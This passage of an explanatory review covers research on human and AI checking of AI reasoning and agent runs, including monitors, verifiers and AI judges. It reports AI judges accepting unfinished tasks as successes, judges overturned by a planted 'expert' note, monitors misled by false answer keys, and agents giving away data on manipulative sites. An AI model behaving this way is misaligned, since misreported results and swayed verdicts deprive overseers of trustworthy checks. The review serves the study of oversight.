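Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, came closer to the experience of watching an agent work. They showed 22 people recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web agent, on sites with *dark patterns*, designs that manipulate users. One site falsely implied that visitors had to register to complete their task. An agent that registers may complete the task but gives away personal details unnecessarily. Participants could pause the recording, let it play to signal approval, or skip the rest if they disagreed.

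Each participant supervised Operator on eight sites and did the tasks alone on eight others. On ten of the 16 sites, supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone. They avoided it equally often on four sites and less often on two. But only 25% of supervisors avoided the needless registration, compared with 40% of people working alone, and only 33% of supervisors uncovered information that one site had disguised. These percentages are imprecise because only about a dozen people supervised each site.

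Avoiding a dark pattern didn't always mean noticing it, because people who stopped a run for some other reason also counted as having avoided it. People reported noticing no dark pattern 66% of the time when they supervised an agent, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several supervisors looked only at what the agent selected. One said of the other products on a page, "I did not even see other ones."

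### Judging process and outcome separately

Even trained annotators agree less about how well an agent carried out a task (the *process*) than about whether it succeeded (the *outcome*). For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), Rosset, Sharma and colleagues hired annotators to judge both for 106 runs by a small web agent, with at least two annotators per run. The annotators then saw an AI verifier's verdict and reasoning, and said whether they agreed with the verifier.

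| Judgement | Agreement before seeing the AI's verdict | Kappa before | Agreement after | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, yes or no | 79.6% | 0.57 | 82.5% | 0.53 |
| Process, yes or no | 72.8% | 0.45 | 72.8% | 0.40 |
| Process, score of at least 0.8 out of 1 | 68.9% | 0.36 | – | – |

"Process" here differs slightly from following the rules. Under the annotation guidelines, an agent that did everything right but met a login page it couldn't pass gets full credit for process, even though the outcome is a failure. An agent that buys something the user never asked for loses credit for process and also fails on outcome. In the researchers' list of typical scenarios, the two judgements differ only when something outside the agent's control prevents success. The list has no case of a bad process with a good outcome, so the kappas are only a rough guide to how well people would agree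 about harmful steps in successful runs.

After seeing the verifier's reasoning, annotators reversed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly always from success to failure. Kappa between their judgements and the verifier's rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Rosset and colleagues take this to mean that the verifier had found failures the annotators had missed. That is plausible, because its reasoning could direct them to a particular screenshot, but annotators who deferred to the verifier would have changed the same judgements.

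The annotators agreed with each other on outcomes slightly more often, but kappa fell. The published figures imply that they called about 39% of runs successful before seeing the verifier's reasoning and about 25% afterwards. With fewer successes, more of their agreement would be expected by chance.

People's first judgements may be too generous in other data sets as well. An expert on the team re-examined 30 runs that annotators had labelled successful in an earlier collection, AgentRewardBench, and considered eight of them failures. Some of the eight may reflect a stricter standard, because the expert applied the team's own guidelines. But the original annotators missed a clear error in at least one run, where the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot and the agent chose a phone screenshot.

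## Which changes to the review task help people find errors?

Changing how the reasoning is displayed has the best evidence so far. In one experiment, students found the faulty step far more often when they saw a solution as a graph of linked steps instead of plain text. There are also good arguments for withholding the answer until the reviewer has given a first verdict, and for using several reviewers. But there is less evidence for these changes, and very little of it concerns people looking for a wrong step in a solution whose final answer is correct.

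### Changing the layout

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had 125 American undergraduates check solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K. Each student judged ten solutions of four to seven steps and named the faulty step in any they considered wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four layouts. The first was plain text. The second showed the reasoning one step at a time, the third showed it as lines of simple program code, and the fourth showed it as a graph in which arrows connect each quantity to the ones calculated from it.

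Someone checking a sum in plain text has to look back for the source of each number and remember what it stood for. To reduce that work, all three interactive layouts put the problem and a summary of its facts beside the reasoning, and gave each quantity its own colour throughout.

| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Mean time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
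| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

People did significantly better on verdicts and on finding the step with the error when they used any of the interactive layouts than when they used plain text. The three interactive layouts did not differ significantly from each other on verdicts, and no two layouts differed significantly on time.

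The paper reports the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for verdicts, step-finding and time, which is very unlikely to be right for all three. The result for time looks the most doubtful, because the averages differ by at most 7 seconds while individual times had a standard deviation of about 40 seconds.

Nine of each student's ten solutions were flawed, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average for any layout. But the graph probably did more than make students readier to call solutions wrong, because it improved step-finding by more than guessing would have. The published scores imply that students called 71% to 82% of the flawed solutions wrong with plain text and 84% to 95% with the graph, depending on how they judged the one sound solution. Every solution had at least four steps, so if the extra flags had been guesses, at most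 a quarter of them would have named the right step. That would have raised the step-finding rate by about 6 points at most, but it rose by 19.

The hit rates themselves would probably be lower in ordinary review, where errors are much rarer and people get used to finding nothing.

#### Did the flawed solutions end in wrong answers?

The flawed solutions that Zhou and colleagues used almost certainly ended in wrong answers. They came from a collection that Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*. GPT-4 altered one step of a correct solution and carried the consequences through the later steps. The paper is unclear about how the researchers then filtered the solutions, but all its worked examples end in a wrong answer. In one problem, Tony walks to a shop on Sunday and runs there on two weekdays, and the correct average for his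 trips is 56 minutes. One flawed version gets the final division wrong and gives 55. Another assumes that an hour has 50 minutes and gives 49.3.

An undergraduate could solve this problem, see that the answer should be 56, and know there was a mistake before reading any of the steps. So the experiment is good evidence that a graph helps people find an error when the answer is wrong, but it doesn't show whether a graph helps when the answer is right. A graph might still help, because a misplaced arrow looks the same either way, but a reader who has already confirmed the answer may not bother to follow the arrows.

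#### Different kinds of error

Each student's nine flawed solutions covered nine kinds of error, including miscalculations, misread numbers, invented facts, wrong formulas and missing steps. Students scored higher with the interactive layouts on most kinds, but accuracy did not differ significantly between layouts for any one kind. Only about 31 students per layout judged each kind, so a difference between two layouts would have had to be around 20 points to be statistically significant. The data are therefore too sparse to show that the benefit extends across different kinds of error, as Zhou and colleagues conclude.

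The missing steps also differed from those in VAIR, the set of right-answer solutions with flawed reasoning. In Li and colleagues' example, the missing step converts Tony's two-hour walk into 120 minutes. A later line then adds 2 to 24 and 24, mixing hours with minutes, so the reader has a false line to find. In VAIR's bike-ride problem, every remaining line is true. A graph could in principle reveal that kind of gap too, because the answer of 25 miles would have an arrow from the 40 miles remaining but none from the 15 miles that should be subtracted. The experiment did not test this.

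It is also unclear which feature helped, since each interactive layout changed several things at once. Showing one step at a time may not matter much, because the code layout didn't do this and its scores were just as good. The problem summary could do harm in real use, because an AI model prepared the content of these pages, and a model that misreads a problem might repeat the misreading in its summary. The green ticks in the redesigned interface for agent runs may have had a similar weakness.

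### Showing what each step depends on

A short arithmetic solution is easy to draw as a graph, but the traces of current reasoning models are harder. They can run to a hundred sentences or more, with false starts and corrections, and it is often hard to see what a given sentence depends on.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence influenced a later one. They used traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 GSM8K problems. To measure influence, they deleted one sentence, kept the rest, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence.

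Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, and participants had to choose the only one that had influenced the target. They also saw what the model wrote when that sentence was missing. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than 48%. Neither a technical background nor spending longer on a question made a difference.

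These results don't mean that people can't follow an argument. In one question, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most readers would probably choose the earlier sentence that reports the 60 metres from the problem. Deleting that sentence changed nothing, presumably because the number is also in the problem. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model began a different sentence.

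To judge whether a step is justified, a reviewer needs to know what logically supports it, which in this example is the sentence with the number. Levy and colleagues' test is more relevant to explaining why a model made a mistake. Someone reading a trace may correctly identify a false step but be wrong about which earlier line led the model to it.

#### ReasonDiag

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) present ReasonDiag, a tool that draws the logical links in a reasoning trace. They first surveyed nine experienced users, who complained that traces were long and repetitive and that they lost track of which premises led to which conclusions, especially when the model went back to correct itself.

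The tool splits a trace into sentences, and an AI model identifies which earlier sentences each one relies on. The tool checks factual claims by searching the web and tests logical steps with a *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of formulas is consistent. The reader sees suspect sentences in red, with red lines to the later sentences that depend on them.

Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag on two flawed traces. In one, a 97-step solution to an arithmetic problem, a mathematics student followed the red lines back from the final answer to a step where the model should have borrowed from the thousands digit but didn't reduce it. In the other, about baseball statistics, a doctoral student traced the answer to a sentence that presented a claim as uncertain. Later sentences repeated the claim as fact without new evidence. This kind of problem is easy to miss in plain text because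 the confident sentence may be far from the uncertain one.

Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating wrong steps. They rated it lower (5.44) for how clearly it showed errors spreading, and one said that with many crossing lines "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which".

Nobody in the ReasonDiag study did the tasks with plain text, so the study didn't directly test the paper's claim that the tool helps people more than plain text does. The paper also doesn't report how many errors people found or how often they objected to sound steps. Interviews and ratings show that people liked the tool, but not that it improved their judgment.

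The red marks are often wrong. On 13 traces that people had labelled sentence by sentence, the detector caught about 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of the sentences it flagged were errors. Chen and colleagues prefer this balance because dismissing a false alarm takes less work than searching a whole trace for an error the tool missed. That is reasonable as long as readers check each flag, but they may pay less attention to unmarked sentences, which contain the remaining fifth of the errors.

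### Giving the answer after a first verdict

Knowing that an answer is right can make reviewers lenient, so one option is to show them the answer only after they have judged the reasoning. Forensic examiners use a comparable procedure called *sequential unmasking*, recording their analysis of crime-scene evidence before they see the suspect's sample. Blind marking in education is a weaker parallel because it usually hides the student's name but not the answer key.

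Yeadon and colleagues tried this order on the physics traces, but their reviewers were eight AI monitors, not people. The monitors judged each trace without the correct answer, with it from the start, and with it provided only after a first verdict, which they could then change. The last column below is calculated from the paper's averages for different kinds of error.

| When the monitor received the answer | First error located, all 107 flawed traces | Flawed traces flagged, right answers only (24) |
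|---|---|---|
| Never | 26% | 52% |
| From the start | 38% | 44% |
| After a first verdict | 42% | 49% |

Reviewers located the most errors overall when they were shown the answer after giving a first verdict. Their performance on traces with right answers also dropped less than when they saw the answer from the start. With only 24 traces, the differences in the last column are too small to rely on.

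The monitors' changes of mind are more informative. After seeing the answer, they flagged 94% of the wrong-answer traces they had first passed, but only 18% of the flawed right-answer traces they had first passed. They also withdrew some flags, and Yeadon and colleagues compared how often they did so with a condition in which the monitors reconsidered without seeing the answer. Seeing the answer raised the withdrawal rate by 41 percentage points for sound traces, where the flags were mistaken, and by 19 points for right-answer traces that contained an error.

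This is a good reason to keep a record of the reviewer's first verdict. A reviewer who drops an objection after learning that the answer is correct could be required to explain what was wrong with the objection, beyond the fact that the answer is correct.

Recording a first verdict would also protect against faulty answer keys. In another experiment, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the monitors a trace's own wrong answer, labelled as correct. In 177 cases, a monitor had correctly located the first error without a reference answer. The monitors passed the trace in 55% of those cases when given the false answer, compared with 1% when given the true one. Some of the original reference answers to these physics questions were faulty, so an answer key could mislead a reviewer by accident.

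People may not behave as the monitors did. They could be more attached to a verdict they have already given, or rush the first reading because they know the answer is coming. But participants in the moral-reasoning study also flagged fewer errors when the verdict was right, which is a reason to think that when people see the answer would matter too.

The main argument against withholding the answer is that people need it. Even ProcessBench's expert annotators struggled when they were unsure how to solve a problem, and a reviewer's first verdict isn't very useful if they can't follow the problem.

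Delaying the answer preserves most of its benefit, because the reviewer still sees it eventually. The delay adds time, which could be considerable for long proofs. It seems most worthwhile when the answer is right, because a right answer doesn't help the reviewer locate an error.

Yeadon and colleagues also tested a more drastic version, in which the monitors judged one step at a time without seeing the answer or any later steps. They located 20% of first errors, compared with 26% when they read the whole trace without the answer. Judging every step separately also gives a reviewer more chances to raise a false alarm on a sound trace. If a reviewer wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, independently at each step, the chance of at least one false alarm in a sound 12-step trace is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. The same arithmetic applies to people who label traces step by step.

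### Planted errors and bonuses

An organisation can add solutions with known errors to the work it gives reviewers, as OpenAI did to monitor its labellers. This measures the share of errors each reviewer catches, but not very precisely. If someone catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points.

Planted errors might also keep people alert by making errors less rare. If 16 of every 100 solutions are flawed, adding 20 more flawed ones raises the share to 30%. Experiments on visual search suggest that this could help but could also increase false alarms. The organisation should therefore also include solutions it knows to be sound.

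The planted errors need to resemble the ones that matter. For the science questions in *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues asked experts for errors subtle enough to mislead non-experts, even those who could search the internet and use a calculator. The experts revised 165 of the 198 AI-written drafts. But the instructions also required each flawed solution to reach a wrong answer. Someone with an answer key could identify the flawed solutions from their answers alone, so these solutions would be a poor test of whether that person reads the steps.

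Bonuses are common in these studies, but their effect is unknown because every participant was eligible. Sun and colleagues offered VAIR's participants a bonus of at most $1.20. Levy and colleagues offered £2 to the better-scoring half of their participants and another £3 to the top quarter. Accuracy in their study was still close to chance, and a bonus can't help much if people don't know what to look for.

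A badly designed bonus could discourage careful reading. Suppose 16% of solutions are flawed and reviewers earn a bonus for each correct verdict. Someone who marks every solution correct without reading it would earn the bonus 84% of the time, while reviewers with the hit and false-alarm rates of VAIR's participants would earn it about 82% of the time.

An organisation can pay such bonuses only on solutions it already has reliable labels for, so it can choose what share of them is flawed. If half are flawed, a reviewer who passes every solution earns the bonus 50% of the time, and one who reviews as well as VAIR's participants earns it 79% of the time.

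### Using several reviewers

Suppose each of three reviewers catches 75% of flawed solutions and wrongly flags 17% of sound ones, roughly as VAIR's participants did. If their mistakes are independent, at least one reviewer will catch a flawed solution 98.4% of the time (1 − 0.25³), but at least one will also flag a sound solution 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³).

Requiring two of the three to agree reduces the false alarms. The hit rate is then the chance that exactly two catch the flaw plus the chance that all three do:

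3 × 0.75² × 0.25 + 0.75³ = 84.4%

The same formula gives a false-alarm rate of 7.7%. The table applies these rates to 100 right-answer solutions, 16 of them flawed.

| Rule for flagging a solution | Flawed solutions flagged (of 16) | Sound solutions flagged (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 12.0 | 14.3 |
| At least one of three objects | 15.8 | 36.0 |
| At least two of three object | 13.5 | 6.5 |

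On these assumptions, a majority vote catches more flaws and raises fewer false alarms than a single reviewer. If a flag from any one reviewer is enough, the group catches nearly every flaw, but someone then has to sort through 36 false alarms.

The weak point is the assumption that reviewers miss errors independently of each other. An average detection rate of 75% can include some errors that nearly everyone notices and others that most people miss. In the extreme case, if everyone catches the same three-quarters of the errors and nobody catches the rest, three reviewers do no better than one. Even if reviewers work separately, a vote helps much less with the hard errors.

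| Chance that each reviewer catches the error | At least one of three catches it | At least two of three catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 99.5% | 92% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 30% | 66% | 22% |

VAIR's participants caught roughly half of the missing steps, and a majority vote would not change that rate. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing an error, a majority vote is less likely to catch it than a single reviewer, because a reviewer who notices it will usually be outvoted.

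Agreement can also mislead when people share a mistaken idea of what to look for. Levy and colleagues asked participants an unusual kind of question. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct on only 10 of those 25.

Reviewers are also more likely to miss the same errors if they all have the same answer key or read the same AI-written draft first. An organisation with three reviewers could vary their tasks. One might judge the reasoning before seeing the answer, and another might list what each step relies on and look for anything missing. It would also make sense to investigate any objection that names a specific step, even if the other two reviewers passed the solution.

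## Can AI checkers make up for what people miss?

An AI checker can read every line of a 200-step log, which few people will do. How much it adds to human review depends on whether it catches the errors that people miss. The best models now catch more flawed solutions with right answers than the adults in the VAIR experiment did. But they have the most trouble with the same kind of flaw as people do, and a right answer also makes them more lenient.

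### How AI models graded the VAIR solutions

Sun and colleagues also had nine AI models grade all 1,001 flawed solutions in VAIR, using the same scale and example gradings as the people they tested. As before, a grader counted as catching a flaw if it gave the solution less than full marks. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Grader | Flawed solutions caught |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
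| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| GPT 5 | 51.6% |
| GPT o1 | 25.2% |
| People (grade-school problems only) | 74.5% |

Except for GPT o1, an older model, the models gave full marks to between 17% and 48% of the flawed solutions. Yet all nine could solve at least 94.7% of the problems themselves and caught at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers.

Sun and colleagues conclude that people outperform most of the models, but the comparison is unfair to the models in two ways. More than half of the models' items were competition problems, on which the models did worse than on grade-school ones. People also marked down about 17% of the sound solutions, while the models marked down between 3% and 10%. If GPT 5's false-alarm rate is in that range, its d′ is between 1.35 and 1.87, compared with 1.62 for people. GPT 5 could therefore tell flawed solutions from sound ones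 about as well as people could, but it was more inclined to give full marks. Fable 5's d′ is between 2.3 and 2.8, well above that of people.

The models easily recognised circular reasoning. Many struggled with shuffled steps, even though one of the example gradings showed how to mark them down. All did poorly on missing steps, where people were also close to 50%. In the bike-ride problem, DeepSeek R1 detected that the solution never subtracts the 15 miles, but excused the omission because the student had supposedly done the subtraction "internally".

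People and models can both be weak at catching the same kind of flaw without missing the same items. If each catches half of the missing steps, together they will catch 75% when their misses are independent but only 50% when they miss the same ones. Sun and colleagues report results for each kind of flaw, not for each item, so the overlap is unknown.

Three process reward models, which score each step, and a fourth model that scores whole solutions caught between 41.6% and 67.8% of the flawed solutions. They caught only 18% to 49% of those with missing steps. The model that caught 67.8% also rejected about a fifth of the sound solutions.

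Sun and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI checkers overlook missing steps. Each remaining line may be valid by itself, so a checker that gives too little weight to earlier lines will find nothing wrong. Many checkers are also trained on labels that depend on whether another model can finish the solution correctly. A strong model can easily fill in a missing step, so the step after it gets a good label. Neither explanation has direct experimental support yet, though both fit the pattern of errors.

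### Does the right answer cause the misses?

Models grading a solution often solve the problem themselves, see that the answers match, and then judge the steps leniently. Sun and colleagues found this pattern by having another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify the graders' written reasoning. Haiku agreed with a person about how a grader had worked in 73 of 100 cases (kappa of about 0.45), so the reported share of graders following each approach is only approximate. A grader's written reasoning also may not reflect what determined its verdict.

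Some of the explanations that Haiku classified as rationalisations are also defensible. GPT 6 Astra gave full marks to the pompous solution about Jeff's toy vehicles, crediting it with the equation t + 2t = 60. Haiku called this a rationalisation because the solution contains no such equation, but the solution's remark that doubling 20 completes the set of 60 amounts to the same thing.

In a more direct test on four models whose internal workings can be inspected, the researchers took flawed solutions that each model had accepted and changed only the final answer, raising it by one. The models then rejected between 51% and 87% of these solutions. In another version, the researchers left the text unchanged but replaced the model's *activations* at the answer (the numbers that represent that part of the text inside the model) with those a wrong answer produces. This reversed between 52% and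 86% of the verdicts.

The final answer clearly has a large effect on the verdict. But raising the answer by one adds a new error, so it is less clear that a right answer had kept the models from noticing the original flaw. If a shuffled solution calculates 52 − 33 = 19 and then gives the answer as 20, a model can reject it for the mismatch without ever objecting to the order of the steps. To rule this out, the researchers would need to count how often the models named the original flaw after the change.

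They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to distinguish sound solutions from flawed ones, using only solutions the model had graded correctly. For one model, the probe was about 89% accurate on new cases of this kind but did worse than chance on flawed solutions the model had accepted. It may therefore have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of whether the reasoning was sound. A second probe, whose training also included accepted flawed solutions, still did little better than chance on them, which is better evidence that the model had no clear internal record of these flaws.

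### What a trusted answer adds

People often give an AI checker the correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues measured how much this helped their eight AI monitors with the physics traces. In the prompt, they described the answer as known to be correct but warned the monitors that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

The main measure was *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of flawed traces correctly flagged and the share of sound traces correctly passed. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

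| Traces | Without the answer | With a trusted answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 237 | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Only the 154 with right answers | 0.586 | 0.597 |

A program that only compared answers, without reading any reasoning, would score 0.888, so the overall improvement is less impressive than it looks. When the monitors had the correct answer, their hit rate rose by 29.9 percentage points on traces with wrong answers. On the 24 flawed traces with right answers, it fell by 8.3 points (95% confidence interval −19.6 to +3.0). Those traces are too few to show that having the answer did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

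Knowing the answer also hid large differences in ability. Without the answer, Qwen3-32B was close to guessing. With the answer, it flagged 96.2% of the wrong-answer traces, and Fable 5 flagged 98.8%. An organisation that tested its checkers mainly on wrong answers could easily conclude that the weaker model was good enough.

Most of the errors in traces that reached the right answer did little damage to the argument, which may partly explain why the monitors missed so many. When the monitors weren't given the answer, they flagged 45% to 57% of the errors that were repaired, incidental or harmless to the result. They flagged the two errors that left the answer without valid support 88% of the time, but two traces are far too few to show that monitors are better at catching serious errors.

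#### When the trusted answer is wrong

Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the monitors an answer key that matched the trace's wrong answer. The share of these traces they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true key and 38.9 points lower than with no key. Better monitors were also affected. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of these traces without a key but only 19.2% with the false key.

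When the researchers supplied a wrong answer from another model's attempt at the same question, flagging of sound traces rose by 58.0 points. In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases, the monitor marked a step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong, although every step was sound according to the reference labels.

A monitor can reasonably give weight to an answer it has been told is correct, but its report may then mislead the person reading it. If the monitor flags step 6, the reader may assume it found the error by checking each step closely, when it may have searched for an error because the final answer didn't match the key. A reviewer can guard against this by having the monitor read the trace again without the key and seeing whether it still flags step 6.

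### AI judges of agent runs

AI judges also tend to be lenient with agents. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs by agents that operate computers and phones. Three people had labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers had settled the disagreements. In two-thirds of the AI judges' errors, they accepted an unfinished task as a success, and this was the most common mistake for every judge.

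The study also has some of the best evidence that people and models struggle with the same cases. The researchers assembled a harder set of 284 runs, mostly ones the human annotators had disagreed on. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted 11% of the failed runs in the full collection but 30% of those in the harder set. One of the smaller open models accepted 98.5% of the hard failures. This suggests that an AI judge is least reliable on the cases where human reviewers most need help, though the evidence is imperfect because the researchers also re-checked each candidate and deliberately chose more failures.

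The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the text of its thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5% to 7%, no more than running the same judge twice with some randomness. This reliance was partly justified, because accuracy fell by 7.2 points without the text. But a log of actions usually comes with the agent's claim to have finished.

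A majority vote of three top AI judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the judges tended to be wrong about the same runs.

Most of these errors involve failures that look like successes, which is a different problem from a bad step in a run that does succeed. A judge that accepts the agent's account of the result may accept its account of the steps just as readily, but OSReward did not test this.

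#### Passing on a mistaken opinion

An AI judge can be swayed by a claimed expert opinion even when it has tools to check the result itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), AI judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. In an added note, the researchers told each judge that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached a confident verdict, which was always the opposite of the judge's own. Depending on the judge and the kind of task, the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts.

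In one run, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but still marked the run as a failure because of the supposed expert's note. In most of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals (67% and 75%), the judge likewise reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

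On four of the five task collections, a false report of failure did more damage than a false report of success. AI judges can therefore be too lenient by default and still reject good work when someone suggests it is bad.

An organisation that has a person and an AI review the same run should have each record a verdict before seeing the other's. If the AI sees the person's verdict first, it may repeat the person's mistake, and its review would then not be an independent check.

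### When people work with AI critiques

OpenAI ran two early studies of whether AI criticism helps human reviewers. In the older one, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people looked for faults in short summaries of stories and articles. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight criticisms written by a model. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their human writers had planted to mislead readers.

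| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

People found considerably more flaws with help, and the share of their criticisms that were valid barely fell. But because they made more criticisms overall, the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Someone using the criticisms to correct a summary would have more useful ones to work from, but would also have to reject more invalid ones.

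For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise computer code. Paid programmers planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than other programmers, even though they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. These reviewers tended to write fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the specialised software involved.

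CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints. Programmers who started from its comments and deleted the ones they judged to be bad wrote more complete reviews than programmers working alone. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did by itself, but more than unaided programmers did, so they evidently accepted some of CriticGPT's mistakes.

In another test, CriticGPT examined answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, people who read its criticism agreed that 24% of the answers deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second reviewer rated answers that the first had called flawless, without seeing any criticism, only 6% got a similarly low rating. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized. Some reviewers may also have deferred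 to persuasive criticism.

CriticGPT is now out of date. OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that it was unsuitable for practical deployment, and describes a later reviewer that can explore a whole software project and run the code. Catching more real bugs with that reviewer still means getting more spurious comments. Developers can tell it to report only serious problems or everything it notices.

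#### False alarms when errors are rare

How many false alarms a person can tolerate depends on how rare errors are. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) tested AI models on pupils' written explanations for mathematics questions. In their hypothetical example, a pupil works out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign "since there are negatives". This gives the right answer, −3, but the same method would give −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the right answer is 3.

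Gemini 3 Flash caught 84% of the flawed explanations that came with right answers. But only about 1.6% of pupils' responses were of this kind, so it raised roughly four false alarms for each flawed explanation it caught. Imran and Bulathwela conclude that it can't do the screening alone, which seems right, but it looks quite useful as a first filter for a teacher. A teacher who read only the flagged responses would read about 7% of the total, and about one in five of those would be a real case, compared with one in 60 without the filter. The teacher would miss the other 16% of cases unless they also read some unflagged work.

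Gemini 3 Flash caught 93.5% of the flawed PRM800K solutions with wrong answers and 83% of those with right answers. But human labellers had already found all of these errors, and a test built from human labels can't measure how often an AI catches errors that people miss.

#### Persuasive but wrong

AI help can also lead people towards a wrong conclusion. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read an AI-written debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy.

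The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Accuracy should fall when the side accusing the innocent suspect uses such a trick, even though readers also see the opposing argument. Ordinary persuasive writing probably has a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models. Still, a reviewer usually sees an AI criticism without an opposing argument.

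Annotators of agent runs reversed 16.6% of their outcome judgements after reading an AI verifier's reasons. They may have been correcting mistakes or giving in to a confident argument, and a study that records only verdicts can't show which. Recchia and colleagues similarly complain that research on AI-assisted review mostly tests whether people reach the right verdict and seldom whether they identify the real flaw.

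None of these experiments gave people an AI critique of a solution that had the right final answer but a known bad step. A good test would include some sound solutions with mistaken critiques and ask reviewers to name any faulty step before and after reading the critique.

### Machine-checked proofs

A program can check every step of some mathematical arguments without relying on an AI model's judgement. A person or, often, an AI writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and what the proof has already established. The result doesn't depend on how believable the theorem is or who wrote the proof.

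Lean's checking solves the problem of missing steps, at least in the formal version of a proof. In Selden and Selden's study, one student argument went straight from "3 divides n·n" to "3 divides n". Lean would not accept this without a reason for that step, such as the theorem that a prime dividing a product must divide one of its factors. It would also reject the argument that began by setting n = 3m, because the student had not yet shown that such an m exists.

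Lean lets authors mark a gap with a placeholder or add their own axioms, so a reviewer should use it to list everything the proof assumes. Lean also checks only the formal proof. An AI that translates a flawed written solution into Lean may fix the flaw in the Lean version but leave it in the written one.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a statement that looks like ordinary algebra can mean something different. A theorem whose conditions contradict each other is also true whatever it concludes. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every triangle with sides of 1, 2 and 5 has an area of 7, because no such triangle exists.

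Reading the statement usually takes far less work than reading the proof, but it can still require expertise, since a short statement may depend on many definitions. A reviewer who knows the proof has passed may also be tempted to skim the statement.

Most physics arguments and agent runs have no complete formal version, but a program can enforce individual rules. For the shop's refund policy, a program could search the log for an identity check before each refund. Someone would still need to notice that this rule doesn't fully capture the policy, because an agent could run the check, learn that the customer's details don't match, and pay the refund anyway.
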